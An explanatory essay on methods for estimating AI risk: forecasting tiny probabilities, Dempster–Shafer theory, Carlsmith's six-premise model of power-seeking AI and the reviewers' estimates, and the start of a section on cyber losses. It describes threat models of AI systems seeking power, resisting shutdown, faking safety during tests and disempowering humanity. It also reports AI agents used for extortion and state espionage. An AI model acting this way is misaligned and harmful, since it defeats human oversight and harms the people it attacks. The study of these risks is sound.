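- **Subjective judgement** lets the forecaster give a number without explaining it. The number still needs similar cases or a reliable model behind it, and without an explanation the forecaster has to earn trust through a track record.

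Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show who is good at judging tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

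The example overstates the difficulty because F and G forecast different events, so luck outweighs the small difference between them. If they forecast the same events, their scores would differ only on events with a chance below 1%. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 would be for such rare events. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the zero-failure bound already suggests that G's figure is too high.

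Their other, stronger objection to track records is that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to another. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it. A good record on a thousand rare events might be just as irrelevant to forecasts about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside why estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom. But they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if estimates of the risk are so unreliable.

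### Why evidence may not bring estimates together

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that forecasters could disagree indefinitely even with perfect reasoning and unlimited computing power. The essay calls a probability canonical if the available evidence pushes every reasonable framework towards roughly the same number. The risk of a large asteroid impact is canonical because observations of orbits bear directly on it.

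Suppose one group of models, the high-risk models, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, and another group, the low-risk models, puts it at 0.1%. One analyst gives the high-risk models 90% of the weight and gets an overall risk of 27%. Another gives them 10% and gets 3.1%. Evidence can bring their estimates closer together only if it is more likely under one group of models than under the other. If both groups predict steady progress without disaster until AI becomes powerful enough to cause one, a year of such progress doesn't change the weights. Even evidence twice as likely under the low-risk models as under the high-risk ones would leave the analysts at 25% and 1.7%.

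People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same news. If a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software, one person may conclude that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, while another may see a warning that will prompt governments to act in time.

If catastrophe is defined as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite record can confirm that one has happened, because humanity might still recover later. Analysts who substitute definitions they can check may choose different ones, and so estimate the probabilities of different events.

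The essay goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter. Under a framework with a 1% annual risk, such a record would have a probability of only 0.004%. The argument works only against frameworks in which the danger begins later, although many worries about superintelligent AI take that form.

To solve this, it proposes that rivals agree in advance on an event that must come before any catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources. They would also have to agree on whether that event should raise or lower their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for similar events in a project with sceptics and concerned experts, but even one of the best would have narrowed the gap between the two groups only slightly.

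### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than one number. Lohn, a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing how a die will land, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces. He thinks ignorance dominates in AI risk and that a single probability hides it.

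His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank.

| Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence for a star? (belief) | One side certainly has a star | 1/6 |
| How far does the evidence leave a star possible? (plausibility) | Two sides are blank, so up to four could have a star | 4/6 |
| How likely is a star? (probability) | One of the three visible sides has a star | 1/3 |

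Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them represents ignorance. When that gap is zero, both equal the probability of the claim. These terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book.

Lohn records an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, with a star in place of the catastrophe, the triplet [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other quantities follow:

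belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N).

Very different triplets can produce the same probability.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and to have three times as much evidence against a catastrophe as for it. A policymaker who trusts this expert knows the odds, and more research would not change them. An expert with the second triplet has almost no evidence either way, so the policymaker has good reason to pay for research and to avoid commitments that are hard to reverse.

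The second expert's 25% is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. Moving a thousandth of the total weight from N to C gives [0.002, 0.002, 0.996], which doubles the probability to 50%. A third expert might say "25%" and mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], with some evidence for a catastrophe, none against it and a lot of ignorance. Lohn suggests that such an expert is using the word "probability" for belief. His formula would give this triplet a probability of 100%.

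Triplets can also show what a disagreement is about. The sceptics estimated roughly 0.1% and the concerned experts roughly 25%. Lohn points out that both groups could have had the same belief of 0.05%, if the sceptics' triplet was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the case against a catastrophe. He doesn't think this happened, since the concerned group had positive arguments for expecting a catastrophe, but nobody asked the questions that would settle it.

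Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

### Combining two experts who disagree

The theory also has rules for combining testimony. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, the jury has an 80% belief in his guilt. The other 20% is ignorance, because an unreliable accusation is not evidence of innocence.

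Lohn applies the rules to two imaginary experts who give a 15% and a 20% chance of catastrophe. If neither admits any ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The first step is to multiply each number in one triplet by each number in the other.

| | Expert B: catastrophe (0.20) | Expert B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert A: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
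| **Expert A: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The total conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 so that it adds up to 1, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

The answer depends heavily on the rule and on how much ignorance the analyst assumes. For example, an analyst who considers the experts 30% reliable multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and treats the remaining 0.7 as ignorance.

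| Assumption about the same two experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| No ignorance | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| No evidence against catastrophe, the rest ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Logarithmic pooling, which resembles an average, is for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently, while Dempster's and Yager's rules are for experts with independent evidence. Most AI experts have read the same research, so pooling seems the better choice. Without the reliability discount, pooling gives 17%, which is between the two original estimates.

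Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if the chance of catastrophe was 50% before either expert spoke, because both estimates then count as independent evidence against it. If the starting point was 1%, both would count as strong evidence for a catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem would give 81%. The answer therefore depends heavily on the starting probability, which Dempster's rule leaves unstated.

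Belief and plausibility are sometimes lower and upper bounds on the probability, as they are for the die, where between one and four of the six sides have stars. But Lohn warns that they are not always bounds, especially when they result from combining conflicting evidence. The 81% in the example, for instance, is far above the plausibility of 4.2%.

Dempster's rule can also produce paradoxes. In a standard example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100% belief. Lohn accepts that such results are an important shortcoming, and that belief and plausibility may turn out less accurate than probabilities because analysts have more practice calibrating probabilities.

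### The case for keeping a single number

The blogger Scott Alexander rejects the idea that a probability should show how much its author knows. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he considers a fair coin, a coin biased towards an unknown side, and an unfamiliar process with two outcomes arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. He argues that the chance of heads is 50% in every case, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the number can ask.

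He adds that people who object to numbers still have to express their judgment somehow. If experts call a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely", a space agency can't tell whether they mean 5% or 25%, and it might make different plans for each. Few people who claim to know nothing about the danger from AI would accept 50%, the figure that complete ignorance would imply, because they already know, for example, that earlier technologies have not destroyed the world.

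Alexander is right about a single bet on a coin, but the amount of evidence matters when a decision can wait. After ten heads in a row, the chance of heads on the next flip is still 50% for a coin known to be fair, but about 92% for a coin whose bias could have been anything. It would be worth paying to watch some flips of the second coin before betting, but not of the first. Lohn's extra questions help distinguish such cases. He would still ask for a probability, so the two proposals are compatible.

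In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that refusing to give a number does not remove the underlying judgement. Hickman argues that calling a risk "negligible" is already a forecast, and so is claiming that restricting AI would increase the risk, which raises the question "by how much?"

Her own illustration shows, apparently by accident, why numbers are useful. A sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is by itself a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. If the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible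 and that a big cyberattack would be worrying, nobody could have found the mistake.

Hickman also describes how Metaculus users put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Over the same period, one news article said that Russia probably wouldn't invade, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and another article said that it would not happen. This shows that numerical forecasts can track changing evidence about an unusual event, but one success is weak evidence of calibration, and the question was resolved within three months.

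### When a range cannot settle a decision

Policymakers have limited money for reducing risks, and Beard and colleagues argue that choosing which risks to address requires quantification. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would do $50 billion of damage. On expected cost, it is worth buying if the chance of the catastrophe is above 2%. A government's decision to buy it or not therefore implies a judgment about whether the chance is above 2%, even if no official writes down a probability.

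If the experts instead give only a range, from 0.1% to 25%, the expected damage is anywhere from $50 million to $12.5 billion, so the precaution looks wasteful at the low end and cheap at the high end. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) describes a natural rule for such cases, which is to prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good at every probability in the range. Here the rule favours neither buying the precaution nor declining it. It would favour buying if the range were 5% to 25%, and declining if the range were 0.1% to 1%.

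Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that suit a range of estimates works in much the same way. A $10 million measure that prevented the same damage would be worth buying at any probability above 0.02%, so nobody would need to agree on a figure within the 0.1% to 25% range. Hickman asks in reply which range they mean. If it includes zero, only policies with other benefits can suit every estimate in it.

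A government can add a rule that forces a choice, but the rule then serves the same purpose as a probability. If the government prepares for the worst case, it buys the $1 billion precaution. Giving the two ends of the range equal weight produces a probability of 12.55%, which also favours buying. Singh and colleagues note that any fixed weighting of the probabilities in a set leads to the same choices as a single probability.

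Philosophers call a set of probabilities used in this way an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that a person who learns something new updates each probability in the set separately, and that the lowest and highest values alone leave out part of what the person believes. People use such sets because limited evidence may not justify any exact number. Isaac Levi thought it was sometimes rational to make no determinate judgement, because any particular figure would be arbitrary.

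The philosopher Adam Elga disagrees in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*. He considers two bets on the same event, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

The first bet is favourable if the event's probability is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%, so someone with a single probability will want at least one of them. But someone whose range runs from 10% to 80% can turn both down, because each is unfavourable at one end of the range, and miss a certain profit. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler disputes Elga's argument and defends using sets of probabilities to represent agnosticism. Someone who knows that both bets are coming can still secure the profit by accepting them as a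 package, but governments often have to decide on one policy before they know what the next choice will be.

Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses another problem with very wide ranges. If a set contains every probability between 0 and 1, evidence never narrows it. Evidence that counts 100 to 1 against a catastrophe moves a starting probability of 50% down to 1%, but it moves 99.99% only to 99%. However strong the evidence is, some starting probabilities are so close to 100% that they hardly move. Excluding the extreme starting probabilities solves this, but someone has to choose the cutoff.

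Even supporters of imprecise probabilities admit that these difficulties are serious. Bradley, who defends the approach in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, concludes that making decisions under such severe uncertainty is "inevitably difficult".

### Scoring a range

Forecasters who give single probabilities can build up a record of Brier scores. The Brier score is strictly proper, so forecasters expect their best score only when they report the probability they actually believe. Singh and colleagues prove that no fixed score gives forecasters the same incentive to be honest when they report ranges.

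A contradiction shows why. Suppose one forecaster believes that the chance of rain is exactly 70%, and another believes only that it is between 60% and 80%. A strictly proper score must make "70%" the first forecaster's best report, so "70%" must have a better expected score than "60% to 80%" when the true chance is 70%. But the second forecaster should report the range only if its expected score is at least as good as that of "70%" at every probability from 60% to 80%, including 70%, and no score can meet both conditions.

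Their solution gives the forecaster a share of whatever the user of the forecast gains or loses by acting on it. After receiving the range, the user randomly chooses how to weight its two ends. If the range is 60% to 80%, for example, and the user puts 30% of the weight on the lower end, the user acts on 74%. The forecaster knows how the user will draw the weights but not which weights will come up. Misreporting either end would lead to worse decisions under some of the possible weights, so the forecaster does best by reporting both ends honestly.

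This method still needs an outcome, so it can't reward honest ranges for human extinction. It could help experts practise giving ranges on shorter-term questions about AI and find out whether those ranges are any good. Without such a test, an expert who always answers "belief 0, plausibility 1" would never be wrong.

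## Breaking the risk from power-seeking AI into steps

Decomposing AI risk into steps and estimating a probability for each can show which part of the argument a forecaster doubts, which a single figure or range for the overall risk does not. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the risk that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He put it at about 5%.

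### Six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so an APS system with the wrong goals might try to gain power and resist attempts to stop it. This resistance would distinguish it from a hazard such as radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist.

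| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to use anyway | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
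| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so unlike in the reactor fault trees, the steps do not need to be independent for their probabilities to be multiplied.

Carlsmith based the first figure on forecasts of AI progress. He gave the second premise 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many jobs, though collections of specialised systems might do those jobs just as well. He found the third premise hard to judge. A system that would not seek power under any circumstances seemed very difficult to build, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking might achieve that. Tests should also reveal many problems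 before release, unless the system successfully pretends to be safe.

Carlsmith gives the fourth premise 65% because some developers will be less careful than others, and competition will push the rest to follow. But smaller failures might lead governments and companies to act first. He compares the $1 trillion with about $770 billion for the Chernobyl accident and $16 trillion for COVID-19 in the United States. Permanently disempowering humanity is much harder than causing $1 trillion of damage, so he gives the fifth premise only 40%.

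He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. He did not claim much precision. Low inputs gave a result of about 1% and high inputs about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%. The updated report gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which premises he had come to consider more likely.

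### The steps as a threat model

Each of Carlsmith's premises corresponds to a point where the catastrophe could be stopped, and his reasons suggest what kind of work would help there. He did not compare ways of reducing the risk.

| Premise | What could stop the catastrophe | Work that would make this more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | Progress stalls, or governments hold it back | Agreements to limit the most advanced systems |
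| 2. Incentives | Specialised systems do the same jobs | Developing useful AI that does not plan strategically |
| 3. Difficulty | Developers learn to control what systems aim for | Research on AI goals, and tests that detect deception |
| 4. Damage | Developers hold back unsafe systems, or early failures lead to stricter rules | Safety testing, liability laws, incident reporting |
| 5. Loss of power | People contain the systems and correct the fault | Monitoring, secure infrastructure, emergency plans |
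| 6. Catastrophe | The AI systems create a good future anyway | Little that anyone could rely on |

Because the probabilities are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the total. Lowering premise 3 from 40% to 20% would reduce the risk to 2.6%, while an equal 20-point cut to premise 2, from 80% to 60%, would reduce it only to 3.9%. These results assume that the later probabilities stay the same, which they might not. If researchers solve the easier versions of the problem in premise 3, the remaining cases will be the hard ones, and premises 4 and 5 may then become more likely.

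*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates the premises as claims that researchers can investigate separately. One claim is that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system with this knowledge could behave well during tests and badly in use, so evidence for the claim would be a reason to raise the estimate for premise 4.

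### What the reviewers thought

Twelve invited reviewers gave their own estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The middle two were 2% and 3.5%. The table shows four of the reviewers' estimates alongside Carlsmith's.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
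| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad's and Carlsmith's overall figures differ by a factor of about 230,000, of which premises 3 and 5 account for a factor of 32,000. Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks it more likely than Carlsmith does that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, so arguing with him about the speed of AI progress would be pointless.

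### Does multiplying steps make the risk look too small?

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He and some other reviewers were worried about what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, the tendency to reach a low probability by splitting an event into many steps.

One cause is reluctance to give high probabilities. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't get more than about 26% after multiplying six steps, however strong the evidence is. Adding more steps lowers the limit further.

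People may also fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier steps had already happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to handle AI carelessly or carefully, and that each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. At the outset, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. The correct probability that all six happen is about 27%, because once a few steps have happened, the world is almost certainly a careless one and each remaining step has a probability close to 90%.

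The third problem is that the product leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, developers might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without the strong incentives in premise 2. Carlsmith acknowledges this omission and treats his figure as a lower bound. He also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that remains under their control.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure much too low. He used only three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the difference comes from Soares's pessimism about each step, since Carlsmith's three-step version gives about the same result as his six-step one.

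*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes a deeper difference between Carlsmith's model, which is conjunctive (catastrophe requires all of the conditions to hold), and Soares's, which is disjunctive (any one of several conditions is enough). In a disjunctive model, humanity has to avoid every danger, so a forecaster who is reluctant to give high probabilities will overstate the risk. If there are six dangers and the forecaster won't go above 80% for avoiding each one, the estimated chance of disaster is 74% or more. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* adds that a list of everything that must go right can leave out the possibility that people muddle through in some unplanned way.

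Carlsmith replies that some events do require many conditions, and that a shorter argument can hide them. Even if multiplying steps biases the estimate, guessing the final answer directly may be no more accurate. He restated the argument in three premises (65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%) and in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and got almost the same answer. He admits that this check is weak because he was already used to thinking with the six premises. Giving the different versions to different people would be a better test.

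### Do the premises assume too much?

The opposite objection is that a premise can contain a disputed claim that nobody has assigned a probability. For example, Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for worrying about power-seeking AI depends on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, including power. He examines the leading defences of the thesis and concludes that none supports a strong enough version. Power may be useful for most goals without AI systems pursuing it to the point of disempowering humanity.

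Carlsmith's list does not include this thesis as a separate premise, although premises 3 and 4 both depend on it. Suppose a reader gives premise 3 a 40% chance assuming the thesis is true, then decides the thesis has only a 25% chance of being true. If premise 3 is false whenever the thesis is false, the probability of premise 3 falls to 10% and the overall probability to 1.3%.

Carlsmith has doubts about his own estimate because detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and because the people he talks to most about AI are heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both problems but says this is difficult.

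Splitting a loaded premise into smaller claims would expose its hidden assumptions, but the extra steps would make the multiple-stage fallacy worse. Carlsmith thinks doing this might be valuable but did not attempt it. The two objections don't establish whether 5% is too high or too low, because the errors they describe bias the estimate in opposite directions and nobody has measured either one.

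### Which average gives the overall probability?

Carlsmith used one figure for each premise, while "Dissolving AI Risk", a 2022 essay by a health economist under the pseudonym Froolow, used a range of answers. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using steps based on Carlsmith's but assuming that advanced AI gets built. A simulation then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times.

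About half of the results were below 3%. Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% was their geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability to odds, multiplies the 5,000 odds together, takes the 5,000th root, and converts the result back to a probability. The ordinary average (arithmetic mean) was about 9.6%.

Critics argued that the overall probability is the arithmetic mean. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, with a 20% risk of catastrophe in one and a 0.2% risk in the other.

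- The arithmetic mean is (20% + 0.2%) / 2 = 10.1%.
- The odds are 0.25 and 0.002. Their geometric mean is √(0.25 × 0.002) = 0.0224, which is a probability of 2.2%.

If there were 1,000 worlds, half in each scenario, about 100 of the first 500 would have a catastrophe, and about 1 of the other 500. That makes about 101 in 1,000, or 10.1%. An insurer who sold one policy in each world, charging $2.20 for a payout of $100 after a catastrophe, would collect $2,200 and pay out about $10,100.

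Froolow described the simulated results as worlds that humanity might be living in, and the arithmetic mean is the right way to combine the risks in different possible worlds. The geometric mean is a form of the logarithmic pooling that Lohn considered, and there is some evidence that it works well for a different task, combining forecasts.

In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, adding more and more uncertainty to Carlsmith's six probabilities lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean. The lower median can easily mislead, since it would be odd if knowing less made people safer. If the argument instead lists six problems that must all be solved to avoid catastrophe, adding uncertainty raises the median risk.

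A two-step version shows why the median falls. Suppose each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If the two are independent, the product is equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as multiplying the two averages of 50%. In general, for two uncertain probabilities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E is the mean and the covariance, cov, measures whether x and y tend to be high together. With independent estimates, the covariance is zero, and extra uncertainty leaves the mean unchanged as long as the means of x and y stay the same. If both steps always have the same probability, the product is either 1% or 81%, and the mean rises to 41%.

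A survey respondent who is pessimistic about one step may also be pessimistic about the others, and picking each answer from a different person removes that connection. When Froolow instead multiplied each respondent's own answers, the arithmetic mean was 17.3%, nearly twice the 9.6% from mixing respondents. Missing answers may explain part of the difference, but 9.6% is probably too low as a summary of what these people believed.

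Froolow borrowed the method from a 2018 paper about why astronomers have seen no alien civilisations. It works well there because the aim was to find the chance that the galaxy has no other civilisations, which can be large even when the average number is high. Carlsmith was estimating the probability of a single event, so the mean is the answer.

The distribution is still worth knowing. A government might stop AI development if it learned the risk was 20%, but do little if it learned the risk was 0.2%. Finding out which scenario is true would be far more useful than refining the average of 10.1%.

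### Finding the most uncertain step

In a product, the factor with the widest range on a logarithmic scale usually contributes most to the uncertainty. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and if the factors are independent, the variance of that sum is the sum of the variances of their logarithms. If the factors also have similarly shaped distributions on the logarithmic scale, each factor's share of the variance is proportional to the square of its range on that scale.

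| Factor | Range | Highest ÷ lowest | Logarithm (base 10) of the ratio | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% to 90% | 3 | 0.48 | 7% |
| B | 10% to 40% | 4 | 0.60 | 10% |
| C | 0.1% to 5% | 50 | 1.70 | 83% |

Factor A has by far the widest range in percentage points, but it contributes the least to the uncertainty in the product. The product could be from 0.003% to 1.8%, a 600-fold range. Learning the exact value of A would leave a 200-fold range, while learning C would leave only a 12-fold range. Researchers should therefore start with C, if it is no harder to study than A.

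The same comparison is possible for the ten reviewers who gave figures for each of Carlsmith's first five premises. Nine of them also gave a figure for the sixth.

| Premise | Range among reviewers | Highest ÷ lowest | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 10% to 90% | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Incentives | 20% to 90% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 3. Difficulty | 0.1% to 80% | 800 | 5.3 |
| 4. Damage | 10% to 95% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
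| 5. Loss of power | 0.5% to 95% | 190 | 4.8 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 50% to 98% | 2 | 2 |

If Thorstad's view is included, the priority is to find out how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power. Without it, the widest disagreements are about whether deployed systems will cause great damage and when APS systems will arrive. Because the ranking depends so much on one reviewer, it is a rough guide at best.

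In Froolow's survey, premise 5, that people would fail to contain a misbehaving AI, was one of the steps that best separated low-risk from high-risk results. It was also the only step on which the 14 self-described experts differed much from the other respondents. The experts put the probability of failure at about 75%, and the others put it at about 50%.

Ranking by logarithmic range gives a fall from 0.1% to 0.01% the same weight as a fall from 10% to 1%, even though the second reduces expected harm far more. The ranking also doesn't identify any observation that would narrow the range.

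### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a method for finding such observations directly. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then asked which events by dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070 would change it. In a conditional tree, each branch shows how the probability would change if an event happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions.

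McCaslin and colleagues rated each question by its value of information, which is how much its answer would change a forecast on average, weighting each possible answer by its probability. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 2%. One event has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 11%, while its absence would lower it to 1%. Another would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The expected change is 1.8 percentage points for the first event and about 0.1 points for the second, so asking about the first is much more useful. The measure they used was more elaborate, the percentage of the uncertainty about extinction that an answer would be expected to remove.

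Eight superforecasters then rated 13 of the questions from the interviews and 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The table shows the best five from the interviews and the best two from the websites.

| Question | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths by 2050, and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.3% |
| AI systems restrict many people's rights or assets by 2030 | Interviews | 3.6% |
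| Revenue from deep learning by 2030 | Interviews | 1.7% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050 | Interviews | 1.6% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible by 2030 | Interviews | 1.4% |
| Success in "superalignment" | Websites | 0.28% |
| A long-running bet on whether AI will pass a Turing test | Websites | 0.27% |

The actual questions were more specific than these summaries. For example, the answer to the second question is "yes" if AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

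Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every popular question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison favored the method's questions, because nobody had designed the popular ones to inform forecasts about extinction. The eight superforecasters also made some of their forecasts in under a minute, and many of them involved very small probabilities. The ninefold figure is therefore rough, but the method did find questions about concrete harms and the control of AI systems that the websites had neglected.

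Even the best question would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty, consistent with the weak cruxes from the institute's project with sceptics and concerned experts. The superforecasters mostly valued evidence of actual harm, which bears on Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5. The experts put more weight on whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human intentions, which is closer to premise 3. Research that answered the experts' questions might therefore not change the superforecasters' minds.

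The method is expensive, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each. It also relies on people correctly predicting how they would change their minds. The researchers propose checking this once questions start to resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast four of the most informative questions and to say how each answer would change their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100.

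## Estimating cyber losses from AI misuse

Cyberattacks happen every day and cost their victims money, so estimates of the losses AI adds should be easier to test than estimates of extinction risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, cite two Anthropic investigations of attackers who used AI. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI agents did 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

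AI developers mostly measure what their systems can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that such scores are only inputs to a risk estimate, because the harm also depends on who attacks, whom they attack and how. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a six-step method for turning scores into expected losses:

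1. Choose attack scenarios.
2. Split each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how each score would change the quantities.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

### From a scenario to a yearly loss

A scenario combines a type of attacker, target and attack. Attackers range from amateur hackers (OC1) to the top operations of the most capable states (OC5). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) narrows the 560 possible combinations to those that are common, realistic and likely to be affected by AI. It applies the method to nine scenarios, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by states.

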